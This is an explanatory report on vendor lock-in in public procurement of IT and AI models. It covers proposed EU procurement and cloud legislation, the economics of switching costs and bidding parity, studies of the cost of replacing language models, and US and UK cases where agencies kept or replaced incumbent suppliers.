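On September 9, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the three 2014 directives on public contracts, utilities and concessions with a single regulation, which would apply in every member state without national legislation. Public authorities in the EU spend around €2.6 trillion a year on procurement, according to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. The Commission proposed the reform partly because the EU's auditors found that competition for public contracts had declined and that tenders with a single bidder had become more common.

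The proposal cuts the number of procedures from five to three. The law firm Loyens & Loeff describes all three. The open procedure becomes the main route, and the buyer can choose to negotiate. In the dynamic procedure, which is for recurring purchases, the buyer invites a pool of approved companies to compete for each contract. In the innovation procedure, the buyer describes a problem instead of a product, tests the solutions that companies propose, and then buys directly from whoever succeeds.

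The dynamic procedure could help a buyer of AI keep access to several vendors. The innovation procedure could create new dependence, because suppliers would generally keep the intellectual property they develop under it, unless an overriding public interest requires otherwise. In the Czech case, IBM's ownership of the code prevented the tax authority from hiring anyone else.

The Commission says only that the Act clarifies when authorities may use sole-source awards, "in particular for emergencies and crises." Lexgo's *Early draft sheds light on the EU's planned procurement reform* reported that an earlier version, leaked in July, significantly reduced the number of grounds for awarding a contract without competition. If the Act kept that reduction, and the cuts included the exclusivity or extra-deliveries grounds, authorities would find it harder to stay with their current supplier by default.

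By contrast, the proposal would loosen the rules on changing a running contract. Changes of up to 15 percent of the initial value would automatically count as minor and need no new procedure. For changes above 50 percent, the authority would have to publish a notice beforehand. Clifford Chance found that in the leaked draft, the 50 percent figure was already no longer a legal limit, only a trigger for publication. A locked-in authority might therefore lose some grounds for a new sole-source contract but gain more freedom to enlarge its existing one.

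The same draft would limit framework agreements with one supplier to three years instead of four, and let those with several suppliers last five. This would reward buyers for keeping more than one vendor, but companies outside the framework would have to wait longer to compete. The Commission revised other parts of the draft before September, including the rule on small changes, so these periods may have changed too.

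The Act would also require public buyers to consider security risks from planning to the end of a contract. The Commission's examples include cyberattacks, espionage and "overreliance on suppliers based in third countries" (countries outside the EU). If a risk occurs, the buyer could exclude bidders or terminate the contract, but, as with the American bans on certain suppliers, it would still need to find a replacement. The European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules* mentions measures to support a more diverse supply chain for contracts linked to critical infrastructure.

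### Who counts as European enough

The most disputed part of the proposal is the "European preference," under which buyers could restrict a tender, require a minimum share of European content, or give European bids an advantage in price or scoring. Kroet and Pandiello (2026) report in *EU's procurement overhaul sets framework for 'European preference'* that the Act would not itself impose a general duty to buy European. It would set common rules for preferences that other EU laws require, and let buyers apply preferences in specified cases.

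Companies from countries that have procurement agreements with the EU would keep the access those agreements guarantee. The United States belongs to the main one, the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, so an American AI company would probably keep its access to many European tenders. The Commission's proposed power would let it restrict that access if the United States failed to give European firms equal treatment, or if it needed to protect strategic interests.

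The Free Software Foundation Europe campaigns for software that anyone may use, study, share and improve. In *Public Procurement Act* (2026), it objects that the proposed Act recognizes such software only as a route to innovation and does not do enough about vendor lock-in. The foundation argues that "choosing a European supplier alone does not guarantee control." It wants those four rights to guide all public software purchases because they let an authority choose who maintains its system.

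That argument fits the Czech case well, since a right to modify the code would have let the tax authority hire another maintenance company. It fits AI less well. An authority with full rights to a model could keep running it after the developer stopped supporting it, but would need the chips and staff, and would still have only one model, with its flaws.

CCIA Europe, a technology industry association whose members include Amazon and Google, thinks the Act goes too far. Its policy manager Mitchell Rutledge, quoted by Peters (2026) in *Public Procurement Act*, argues that restricting established global cloud, software and AI providers would mean less choice, higher costs for taxpayers and slower digitalization. He adds that the proposal could conflict with the EU's trade commitments and would let authorities "pick and choose tender winners." The association's members have an obvious interest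 in the outcome, but his point about choice is serious for anyone worried about depending on a single vendor.

The Act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to it. Ministers debated it on December 3, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). Clifford Chance reported in July that 17 member states would prefer a directive, which would leave them room to adapt the rules. In *Commission proposes EU Public Procurement Act*, Jones Day considers adoption unlikely before late 2027, and the rules would apply only two years after the Act enters into force. Directive 2014/24/EU will therefore probably govern European AI purchases until at least 2029.

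### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

A second proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act from June 2026, aims to expand Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers. Its procurement rules would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services, with higher levels offering more protection from foreign control. Public bodies would assess the risks of an activity and buy cloud services at the matching level. Because agencies usually reach AI models through the cloud, these rules could determine which models they can use.

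*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026), a report for the Open Future foundation, concludes that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. The main reason is that an activity qualifies for the higher levels only if it contributes to "the preservation of public order," which leaves about 70 percent of public-sector activities at level 1, outside the proposal's risk assessment. The report also warns that authorities may not be free to demand more protection for ordinary work than its assigned level requires.

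Level 2 would still allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements involving the large American providers. Level 3 would generally exclude foreign control, but the Commission could later exempt "associated" countries. The proposal covers dependence on software but not hardware, so a service could pass the assessment while running entirely on American chips.

Irion recommends making the use of several vendors or clouds the default, whereas the proposal only makes it an option for authorities to consider. Irion also recommends replacing the duty to encourage open source with an "open source first" rule, similar to the one the FSFE wants in the Public Procurement Act.

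The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European organizations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. By November a draft report was circulating in the European Parliament. European telecom operators welcomed its general direction but worried about extending the mandatory requirements to private operators of critical services, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*. Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on a text. The EU's Data Act, already law, makes it easier for customers to switch cloud providers.

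### Does a European supplier reduce dependence?

Foreign control is a risk because a decision in Washington could cut off a European ministry that relies on an American model. Switching to a European supplier would reduce this particular risk.

The other dangers don't depend on the vendor's nationality. A European company can also go bankrupt, raise its prices, forbid a use the government wants, or release a model with a hidden flaw. IBM's hold on the Czech tax system came from a copyright clause, and a Czech-owned firm with the same clause would have had the same hold.

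A preference for European vendors could also leave an authority with fewer choices. Few European companies make general-purpose language models, and France's Mistral is the best known. If a ministry excluded American and Chinese vendors and only one European firm met its requirements, that firm would have no rivals for the contract. It would be in a stronger position to set prices and terms than an American supplier that had faced several competitors.

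Supporters of a preference for European vendors can reply that there are few of them partly because governments buy elsewhere. Connect Europe (2026), the telecom operators' association, wants public demand to create market opportunities for European providers. If that brings in new companies, authorities will eventually have more vendors to choose from. This could take many years, and an authority that gave up its foreign vendors at the start would be most dependent while it waited.

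Much therefore depends on whether authorities add European suppliers to their current ones or replace the current ones with them. A ministry that used an American model daily and kept a European one connected and tested for the same task could keep working through a foreign ban or the failure of either company. Irion's default of several vendors would push authorities toward this, but it would need to cover models as well as cloud contracts, because two European clouds can host the same model.

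## Why can a fair tender still leave the incumbent in place?

US and European rules both protect a rival's chance to bid. But to win, the rival usually has to beat the incumbent by more than it would cost the agency to switch vendors, and the incumbent can set its bid with that in mind.

Suppose an agency re-competes its contract for an AI assistant, and switching vendors would cost it $30 million. Because it would have to spend that money, it adds $30 million to every challenger's bid and accepts the lowest total. It announces this method in the solicitation and treats all challengers alike.

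In Case A, the service costs the incumbent $100 million to provide and the best rival $90 million. The rival cannot bid below $90 million without losing money, so its total cannot fall below $120 million. The incumbent wins by bidding just under $120 million and makes a profit of nearly $20 million.

Suppose instead that the agency compares the bids alone, a policy known as bidding parity. The incumbent cannot go below $100 million, so the rival bids just under that and wins. The agency pays the rival about $100 million and spends another $30 million on the move, so it ends up $10 million worse off than if it had counted the switching cost.

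In Case B, the incumbent's cost is $95 million and the rival's is $98 million. The incumbent wins under either method, but at very different prices.

| | Agency counts the switching cost | Agency ignores the switching cost |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: incumbent's cost $100m, rival's $90m | Incumbent wins at about $120m | Rival wins at about $100m, and the agency pays $130m in all |
| Case B: incumbent's cost $95m, rival's $98m | Incumbent wins at about $128m | Incumbent wins at about $98m |

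Bidding parity saves the agency $30 million in Case B because it stops the incumbent from charging more because leaving is difficult. It costs the agency $10 million in Case A because the rival's lower costs do not offset the cost of switching. The agency sees the bids but not the bidders' costs, so it may not know in advance which case it is in.

### The dispute over mainframes

In the 1970s, GSA supervised federal agencies' big purchases of mainframes, the large central computers of the time. It was widely believed to give little weight to the cost of converting programs to run on another maker's machine, and agencies complained that this forced them into unnecessary switches. In a 1980 report, GAO examined six purchases and concluded that counting conversion costs would have changed the result in two. Around the same time, GSA began estimating those costs before each purchase and adding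 them to the bids of vendors whose machines were incompatible.

Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, objected that GAO had assumed bids would be the same under either policy. In their model, two suppliers sell interchangeable mainframes to many government offices. One has higher costs, and each office already has machines from one of the two suppliers.

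If the government ignores switching costs, the cheaper supplier wins every office at a price just below the dearer supplier's cost. Offices that had the dearer supplier's machines must also pay to convert. The government's average cost per office is then

*c* + *m* × *S*

where *c* is the dearer supplier's cost, *m* is the share of offices tied to that supplier, and *S* is the average switching cost. If the offices count switching costs, the average becomes

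*c* + *S* − *m* × *K*

where *K* is how much less an office tied to the dearer supplier pays, on average, than an office tied to the cheaper one. With the figures from Case A (costs of 100 and 90, and a switching cost of 30 at every office), *K* is 10 and the two averages are 100 + 30*m* and 130 − 10*m*. Ignoring switching costs is therefore cheaper for the government unless more than three-quarters of its offices are tied to the dearer supplier.

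The right policy depends on whether the incumbents have lower costs than their challengers. Cabral and Greenstein note that the records of the 1970s debate don't cover whether this was true of IBM and Univac, the dominant suppliers at the time.

Counting part of the switching cost when comparing bids can be better than counting all or none of it. In the paper's example, the suppliers' costs are 1.1 and 1, each supplier is the incumbent in half the offices, and switching costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best policy is to count 21.5 percent of the switching cost. By the paper's formula, the government then pays about 1.21 per office, compared with 1.35 if it ignores switching costs and 1.55 if it counts them in full. Incumbents can add only about a fifth of the switching cost to their prices, and offices leave the more expensive supplier only if they can switch fairly cheaply.

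The model assumes that everyone knows everyone's costs and that each office buys once. It also assumes that the government keeps its promise to ignore switching costs, even though an office tied to the more expensive supplier would often do better by breaking it. GSA could enforce the promise because it chose the winner itself. A contracting officer who works for the agency that wants the service would find this harder. The weakness of counting switching costs is that GSA could not easily tell whether an agency was exaggerating them, and staff who like their current supplier have a reason to do so.

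Neither policy gives the agency a second supplier. If the agency ignores the switching cost, it replaces one vendor with another in Case A and gets a better price from the same vendor in Case B.

### How much incumbency was worth

In *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, Greenstein (1993) tested whether federal agencies went back to the same mainframe suppliers. Greenstein compared successive federal inventories of computer equipment from 1972 to 1983 to work out what each office owned and what it bought next (an earlier version, Greenstein 1990, sets out the data in full). Among offices with machines from only one supplier, 84 percent of Honeywell's customers chose the same supplier again, as did 73 percent of Univac's and 56 percent of IBM's. In private industry, about 90 percent of IBM's customers stayed.

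An office may return to a supplier because that supplier makes the kind of machine it needs. To account for this, Greenstein fitted a multinomial logit, a statistical model that estimates the probability of choosing each of several options, to 559 purchases from the five largest suppliers. The model controlled for the size and purpose of the machine and for which part of the government was buying. Having a supplier's system on site still multiplied the odds of choosing that supplier over any given rival by nearly six. How much money an office had invested in those machines had no reliable effect. This would make sense if most of the switching cost is a one-time expense, such as setting up an operating system and training staff.

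IBM's advantage as the incumbent depended on which of its machines an office had. Offices with machines from its 360 and 370 families, which were compatible with one another, returned to IBM about as readily as other offices returned to their suppliers. Offices with only older IBM machines, which had few compatible upgrades, were no more likely to choose IBM than if it had never supplied them, because they faced a difficult conversion whichever company they chose.

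The study cannot show why offices stayed with the incumbent. High switching costs would explain the pattern, but so would satisfied customers, or a mixture of the two that government oversight weakened. The estimates also do not separate purchases that agencies put out to tender from those they made directly. Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, found that long experience with an incumbent was one factor in whether an agency held a competition at all, so part of the measured advantage may come from purchases where the incumbent never faced a tender. Greenstein (1995), in *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors*, used federal agencies' own studies of conversion costs and concluded that mainframes of the late 1970s had many features of lock-in, though other factors also mattered.

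### Cheap at first, expensive later

Before the first contract there is no incumbent, and companies compete to become one. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) work through a simple case with two identical companies, two contract terms, and a customer that will face a switching cost after the first term. Neither company can commit to a second-term price.

In the second term, the company in place can charge its cost plus the switching cost, because a customer that left would pay the switching cost on top of the rival's price. Both companies foresee this, so in the first term each is willing to bid as low as its cost minus the switching cost. If each term costs $100 million to provide and the switching cost is $30 million, the winner charges $70 million and then $130 million. The customer pays $200 million in total, the same as it would without a switching cost. The companies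 bid low in the first term to win a customer that will find it hard to leave, not to drive their rival out of business.

Lock-in would do little harm to a buyer's budget if suppliers bid away all their future gains to win the first contract, but they usually don't. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that a company that loses the first round can often still expect to profit later, so it has less reason to bid that low. Most theoretical models find that switching costs raise suppliers' profits, though Klemperer says there is little convincing real-world evidence of this.

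Charging little at first and more later also distorts what people buy. Klemperer's example is a printer priced below cost, with expensive ink. The buyer chooses a better printer than it needs and then prints too little. An agency that gets an AI assistant almost free, as some federal agencies did through one-dollar offers, might build it into more of its work than it would have at full price. That would raise its switching cost before the next tender. The later price may also fall in a different year's budget and under different officials, so the people who accept the discount may have little reason to worry about the later price.

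A vendor can also take advantage of a locked-in customer without raising the price. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies the economics of switching costs to AI vendors and their customers. In its theoretical model, switching costs mean that customers can do less about the problems their monitoring detects, so the vendor has less reason to fix them. An agency that finds its AI model unreliable can complain, but the vendor may know that the agency won't leave over a moderate fault.

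An agency can prevent most of this by fixing future prices and quality before it signs, while companies are still competing. Farrell and Klemperer explain that companies then compete on the total cost of the relationship, and it no longer matters how that total is divided between years. Priced options partly achieve this if the agency weighs them in the original competition. With AI, it is hard to specify what the vendor must deliver, since a fixed price for a model is of little use once the vendor withdraws it. The fixed prices also end with the last option, and the agency then faces the incumbent with whatever switching costs have built up. An agency could instead promise to ignore switching costs at the next tender, but companies that believed the promise would have no reason to offer the early discount.

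### How hard is it to replace an AI model?

Replacing a language model can be much easier than replacing a mainframe. Software usually reaches the model through a standard interface, so in the simplest case a programmer changes little more than the model's name. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that applications on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering models from many companies, commonly use several models at once.

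The work of switching models grows with what the customer has built around the model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied almost 4,000 changes developers made to public code after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. The table gives the median size of a change for each kind of application.

| Kind of application | Files changed | Lines of code added |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the model prompts (written instructions) and nothing more | 2 | 6 |
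| Agent that uses software tools to carry out tasks | 5 | 63 |
| Searches a collection of documents and answers from them | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model, trained further on the customer's own examples | 14 | 693 |

These figures probably understate the work of changing vendors, because only 8 percent of the developers who named their new model had moved to another company's model. They also leave out testing and approval, which a government agency would take more seriously than most hobby projects do. The differences between the rows are more informative than the totals. Fine-tuning is the hardest to move because the extra training applies only to the old model, so the customer has to repeat it on the new one.

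In the mainframe era, IBM lost its advantage with customers whose old machines had no compatible successor. Rivals have not had the same opportunity when AI models are retired. About 70 percent of Kim's developers stayed with the company that had withdrawn their model, and another 16 percent added a second provider. One likely reason is that a company's new model works with the software written for its old one. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a system of research agents in which adding a model from a different family required changes to the surrounding software, but adding another from the same family did not.

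Prompts tuned for one AI model mostly still work on another, with some loss. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) found that prompts tuned for a model raised its scores by 3.5 points on average, while prompts tuned for a different model raised them by 1.3. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving tuned prompts from one model to another lowered accuracy by 1.4 percent on average compared with each model's ordinary performance. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such moves improved the second model's results on chess puzzles, and 16 made them worse.

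The averages are small, but an agency switching between two particular models could get an unusually bad result. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts to the shortest version that still worked on each model, then tried them on other models. Most still worked, but the prompt shortened for one model failed on all five others. An agency would have to test its own prompts on a new model before relying on them.

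The evidence on agents is more mixed. *MuninAI* cites tests in which switching to a stronger model made several specialized agents perform worse, apparently because their developers had built the surrounding software to suit the old model. But *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) tuned the software around a coding agent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found that the tuned software also improved the performance of every other model tested, with larger gains for models from other companies. Software that gives an agent generally useful tools may transfer better than software that corrects one model's habits.

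An agent can also keep its memory and instructions but behave differently after moving to another model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) gave three models the same stored state and measured how often they followed their rules under pressure. All three complied about 94 to 97 percent of the time, but two of the three pairings differed by 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points. Even that difference could matter to an agency whose agent handles thousands of benefit claims.

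*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that had to replace Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service handling 5.3 million chats a month. The company tried three ways of adapting the old prompt to a new model, and none was clearly better than leaving it unchanged. Most of the work was vetting candidates for bias, privacy and licensing, checking that they were available in every region, and comparing their answers with the old model's. Two candidates dropped out because they could not reliably produce the required output format. The company ended up with models from two other makers, at lower cost and with quality at least as good. But it had a well-defined task and its own method for judging answers, which many agencies would have to develop first.

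These measurements cover software, but not the time it takes staff to learn a new assistant, or the time it takes to connect the new model to restricted data and get it through a security review. Those may be the largest costs for a government, and the Pentagon expected its move away from Anthropic to take months. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) adds that chat histories, and the personalization built on them, do not easily move between providers. As evidence that switching costs matter, it notes that proprietary models still handled about 80 percent of the text on OpenRouter in mid-2025, at an average price of $1.86 per million tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $0.23 for openly available models. But OpenRouter makes changing models unusually easy, so many of its customers may have chosen the expensive models because they thought they were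 better.

An agency must do some of this work even if it keeps its vendor. Casey and colleagues report that their company has to replace its models roughly every 12 months. Cabral and Greenstein do not count an expense as a switching cost if the buyer would face it with any supplier, including the incumbent. Suppose that $10 million of the $30 million in Case A is for testing that the agency would also have to do on the incumbent's next model. The true switching cost is then $20 million, and the incumbent can charge about $110 million instead of $120 million. If the agency still adds the full $30 million to the rivals' bids, the incumbent can charge an extra $10 million.

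Companies that buy AI seem to keep their old vendors and add new ones. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites survey figures in which 11 percent of corporate teams changed model provider in a year, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from an existing vendor. Yet OpenAI's share of corporate spending on language models fell from 50 to 27 percent between 2023 and 2025, and Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. If government agencies behave the same way, new vendors will win tenders for new work much more easily than they will replace an incumbent when its existing work is re-tendered.

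## Have tenders and renewals dislodged incumbents in government IT?

Tenders have sometimes dislodged incumbents in government IT, although in theory an incumbent should win most tenders in which the buyer's switching costs are high. The US Department of the Interior, which runs the national parks, has changed its email supplier through open competition twice since 2010. In several other well-documented cases the incumbent stayed, sometimes because officials broke the rules and sometimes because the rules allowed them to keep the same supplier.

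### Interior changed its email supplier twice

In 2007 the US Interior Department had thirteen email systems and wanted to replace them with one. By May 2010, IBM's Lotus Notes handled 68,256 of its 84,790 mailboxes and Microsoft handled the rest, but senior officials preferred Microsoft. As Judge Braden recounts in *Memorandum Opinion and Order Issuing a Preliminary Injunction* (2011), in June 2010 they expanded an existing contract with the reseller Dell to move 5,000 mailboxes to Microsoft as a pilot, and told Google that they had not decided how to buy the new system. In July they made Microsoft's online suite the standard for the whole department, and in August they invited offers for that suite alone.

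GAO dismissed Google's protest because Google lacked the standing GSA contract it needed to bid. Google and its reseller Onix then sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which accepted that both would have competed if Interior had let them.

In January 2011 Judge Susan Braden ordered Interior to halt the purchase. She found that the July decisions amounted to choosing a supplier without competition and violated the Competition in Contracting Act and the FAR. The official who signed them was not the contracting officer and did not appear to be the senior procurement executive, who had to approve a purchase of that size. In the paperwork, Interior cited no legal exception, left Google off the list of interested companies, and proposed no steps to remove barriers to competition.

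Braden also faulted Interior for ignoring the cost of "organizational lock-in," a phrase from a report in the department's own files about products that make alternatives difficult to use. Interior's technology chief had proposed reconsidering the choice in early 2013, but Braden pointed out that the department would have finished moving to Microsoft by then. Agencies usually count switching costs when deciding whether to leave a supplier, and her reasoning implies that they should also count them before choosing one.

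Braden's order was preliminary and did not decide whether choosing Microsoft was irrational. She found no basis for Google's allegations of bad faith, and no improper conduct by Microsoft. But the order came before most of the mailboxes had moved, so companies could still compete for the work. In September 2011 Interior began again by asking companies for information, and Google and Onix dropped their case, according to Federal News Network's *Interior to start over for cloud email with an RFI* (2011).

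Onix won the new competition in May 2012 with an offer of about $35 million. Nextgov's *Interior awards $35M cloud email contract to Google vendor* (2012) put this 40 percent below the earlier Microsoft award. Fox Business' *Google Wins U.S. Government Contract for Email, Collaboration Software* reported a seven-year term, compared with five years and $59.3 million for Microsoft. Later reporting described a five-year deal with a two-year extension. The Google contract was cheaper per year either way, though some of the saving may reflect falling cloud email prices between 2010 and 2012.

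The US Department of the Interior replaced Google, its incumbent supplier, with Microsoft. Federal News Network reported in 2019 that the department had awarded a ten-year, $94 million contract to Planet Technologies and two partners to move 84,500 users to Microsoft's Office 365. Nobody protested the award. The move took about a year from the award, and Google's contract ended in March 2020. The department's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2021) records that it moved all its email and documents across and rebuilt its Google forms and custom applications in the Microsoft system. Google confirmed in August 2020 that it had deleted the data.

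Several things made these replacements possible. In 2012 most of Interior's staff had to change email systems whoever won, so neither Google nor Microsoft had an incumbent's usual advantage with them. Google had also obtained the necessary federal security certification in July 2010, which it had lacked during Interior's early market research. In 2019 the two-year extension of Google's contract gave the department time to hold a competition and switch. Interior managed the transfer itself and had to rebuild only its forms and custom applications.

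But in the second competition, the department went back to the company that already dominated federal office software. The case is good evidence that an agency can leave a cloud vendor, but weaker evidence that a smaller challenger can keep the contracts it wins. A government can also leave a dominant supplier by political decision, as the German state of Schleswig-Holstein did with Microsoft.

### Agriculture and the $112 million

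In 2021 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) needed to renew its licenses for email, word processing, video calls and much else. It invited offers from companies on a multiple-award contract, but only for Microsoft products. For a purchase like this, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) required USDA to show that a particular product or feature was essential, and that its market research indicated rival products didn't meet its needs and couldn't be modified to do so.

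Westwind, a small business selling Google Workspace, protested. USDA replied that it had used Microsoft's tools for more than 20 years and had 122,531 users to support across about 7,500 field offices. It estimated that moving to another supplier would take at least three years under normal conditions, or four with so many staff working from home.

GAO ruled against USDA in *Westwind Computer Products, Inc.* (2021). As GAO understood it, USDA argued that Microsoft's special feature was that its products were "already in use," which the FAR does not accept as a reason. USDA's market research had also not assessed Google's product. For example, it counted the work of reinstalling every server, while Westwind said that Google Workspace runs in a web browser and would not require this.

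Interior's move from Google to Microsoft casts some doubt on USDA's estimate that switching would take three to four years. Interior moved 84,500 people in about a year, and USDA had only about 50% more. A slower move would be plausible for USDA, which had more systems connected to its office software and was facing a pandemic and a severe fire season. But nobody outside USDA had tested its estimate. GSA had a similar problem in the 1970s with agencies that might exaggerate the cost of leaving their mainframe supplier.

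The protest showed that USDA had failed to apply the rules, but the remedy was weak. GAO recommended that USDA either write a proper justification for buying only Microsoft or hold a competition without that restriction, so the department could in principle keep its supplier by doing better research. USDA had already canceled one Microsoft-only solicitation that spring after an earlier protest by Westwind. Its licenses expired on September 30, and GAO did not rule until December 8. An agency whose licenses have expired still has to keep its software running, and the incumbent is the obvious company to ask.

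The case is best known for a $112 million figure from a study by Michael Garland, a procurement consultant, which the technology trade association NetChoice (2023) summarized. According to the study, the government spent that much more on Microsoft Office than Google Workspace would have cost, to avoid what officials thought would be even higher switching costs. FedScoop identified the buyer as USDA. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) credits the figure to GAO, but GAO's published decision contains no price comparison, and GAO deleted even the estimated value of the order.

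Garland's figure may still be right. The $112 million comes to a little over $900 per USDA user, and retraining staff and converting files could plausibly cost that much. If switching would have cost more than $112 million, paying the difference was sensible for that one contract, but the protest suggests that USDA did not know whether it would. The NetChoice (2023) handout on the study describes the switching costs only as "perceived" to be higher.

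### When leaving costs more than the contract

The Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains the US Navy's ships, runs a cloud system that holds classified test data and supports fleet planning. It was built on Microsoft's Azure using services that only Microsoft offers. By 2025, fifteen Navy organizations depended on it.

NAVSEA wanted to move the system onto the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's shared cloud contract and the successor to JEDI. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle all hold that contract, and each normally gets a fair chance at every order. An agency may skip this requirement if the service is so unique or highly specialized that only one of the companies can supply it at the quality required. In April 2025 NAVSEA asked all four what they could do. Amazon, Google and Oracle confirmed that they could not support the system in its current form or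 in the time available, and NAVSEA gave the order to Microsoft.

NAVSEA's *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions* explains that another provider would have to "re-engineer the solution from the ground up", obtain new security approvals, and run the old system alongside the new one during the move. The public copy omits the price, but GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026) reports that the order was worth about $64.6 million over three years. NAVSEA estimated that leaving Azure would cost $80 million and take at least 36 months.

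On those numbers, a rival could have offered its cloud for free and still been the more expensive choice. A bidding-parity policy, which ignores the switching cost, can save a buyer money in other cases, but it would not have helped much here because the Navy could not have gone without the system for three years. The Navy's main protection on price was the price list Microsoft had agreed to while it still had to compete for a place on the shared contract.

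The Navy replaced one incumbent but kept the same underlying cloud. G2 Ops, a small business, had run the old cloud system since 2021. Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025) reported that G2 Ops had won that work competitively, and NAVSEA listed it as a contract reserved for small businesses. GAO described it as an award under a small-business research program, which does not always require competition. G2 Ops told GAO that Microsoft had refused to renew its license to resell Azure.

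G2 Ops protested that it should have received the order under the research program, and GAO disagreed in February 2026. GAO did not examine whether the Navy should have avoided depending on Azure, because nobody had asked it to. According to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Cloud Award Violates Research Program, Suit Says* (2026), G2 Ops took its complaint to the Court of Federal Claims in May.

Interior and Agriculture failed to apply the rules. The Navy case shows a weakness in the rules themselves, because they require an agency to consider whether another company can do the work now, but not who made the work so hard to move. Under the ruling on IBM's Czech tax system, an EU civilian authority would also have had to show that it was not responsible for the exclusivity. In its justification, NAVSEA promised to reduce barriers to competition by packaging future software in open containers,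 which are easier to move between clouds, but it set no deadline.

Adding a second supplier did not end NAVSEA's dependence on individual vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2's Protests* (2026) reported that the command had also given Amazon a $76 million order without competition, for the same kind of migration. The command now buys from two cloud companies, but neither order shows that one could take over the other's work. In January 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) announced the start of an audit, required by a Senate report, of the Pentagon's sole-source cloud awards.

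### Extensions and bridge contracts

When a contract runs out, an agency can put off a new tender by signing a bridge contract, a short contract or extension that keeps the incumbent working until the agency awards the next long one. Unless the original contract already allowed for the extra months, a US agency needs a legal exception to do this without competition. The exception may be easy to justify, because services such as email or tax collection could otherwise stop while officials evaluate bids. But each extension gives the incumbent more time to become harder to replace.

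NAVSEA used two three-month extensions to keep its old arrangement going until November 2025. The UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used a much longer extension. In 2004 Capgemini and Fujitsu won a ten-year contract called Aspire to run HMRC's IT. They replaced the previous supplier and became the new incumbents. Between July 2004 and March 2014 HMRC paid the Aspire suppliers £7.9 billion after inflation, including £1.2 billion in profit for the main suppliers, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014). The Register (2014) put the original estimate at £3 billion to £5 billion.

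The contract accounted for 84 percent of HMRC's technology spending. HMRC then extended it for three years, to June 2017, to keep its services running. By then the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates UK government policy, was trying to steer departments away from such large deals. European procurement rules, which then applied in Britain, required HMRC to put the original contract out to tender, but the pressure to break it up came mainly from government policy.

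The suppliers did a decent job in many ways. The average HMRC employee lost 387 minutes of work to IT failures in 2013–14, down from 2,736 minutes in 2007–08. The auditors mainly criticised HMRC, which had shown a "lack of rigour" in managing the contract and had to rebuild its own expertise. When HMRC began planning to split the work among many suppliers, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee worried that this would put tax collection at risk.

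According to Accountancy Age's *HMRC does not have the capability to deal with Aspire switchover* (2016), HMRC set aside £700 million to replace its Aspire contract and expected to save about £200 million a year afterwards. At that rate, the savings would cover the budget in three and a half years. Leaving would therefore look worthwhile over a new ten-year contract but not over a three-year extension, so an agency that only considers the next three years each time could stay with its supplier indefinitely. This comparison is rough because some of the £700 million probably went on modernization that HMRC needed anyway. In 2016 HMRC expected to finish the replacement in 2020, three years after the extended contract was due to end.

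The Interior Department extended its Google contract for two years, used the time to hold a competition, and then replaced Google. The length of a bridge contract matters less than whether the agency uses it to prepare a real alternative.

Even a well-timed re-competition can leave the incumbent with most of the advantages. Drawing on experience of overseeing technology work at the US Treasury, Burton (2025) writes in *Vendor capture and the limits of fast government reform* that big federal IT contracts usually expire after five to eight years. The incumbent then argues that nobody else can run a system full of its custom settings and proprietary code. The old and new suppliers may overlap for only a few months, and the old one has little reason to help its competitor. The agency may have no staff who understand the system well enough to step in.

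Staff may also not want to change suppliers. Burton describes one system that was ideal for moving to a new supplier because it had few connections to other systems and better technology was available. Its managers could not imagine anyone else running it. When it crashed, they praised the vendor for spending all night on the phone fixing it. We can't tell from such stories how common the problem is, and a manager who trusts a familiar supplier may be right. But a contracting officer who depends on those managers to describe what the agency needs will find it hard to write a neutral tender.

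### Competition between sellers of the same product

These cases don't show how often federal software tenders are open in practice. Garland tried to measure this in a 2023 study supported by NetChoice, and found that Microsoft and Oracle had won 25 to 30 percent of their federal contracts without meaningful competition. The study also estimated that a 5 percent improvement in prices would save up to $750 million a year.

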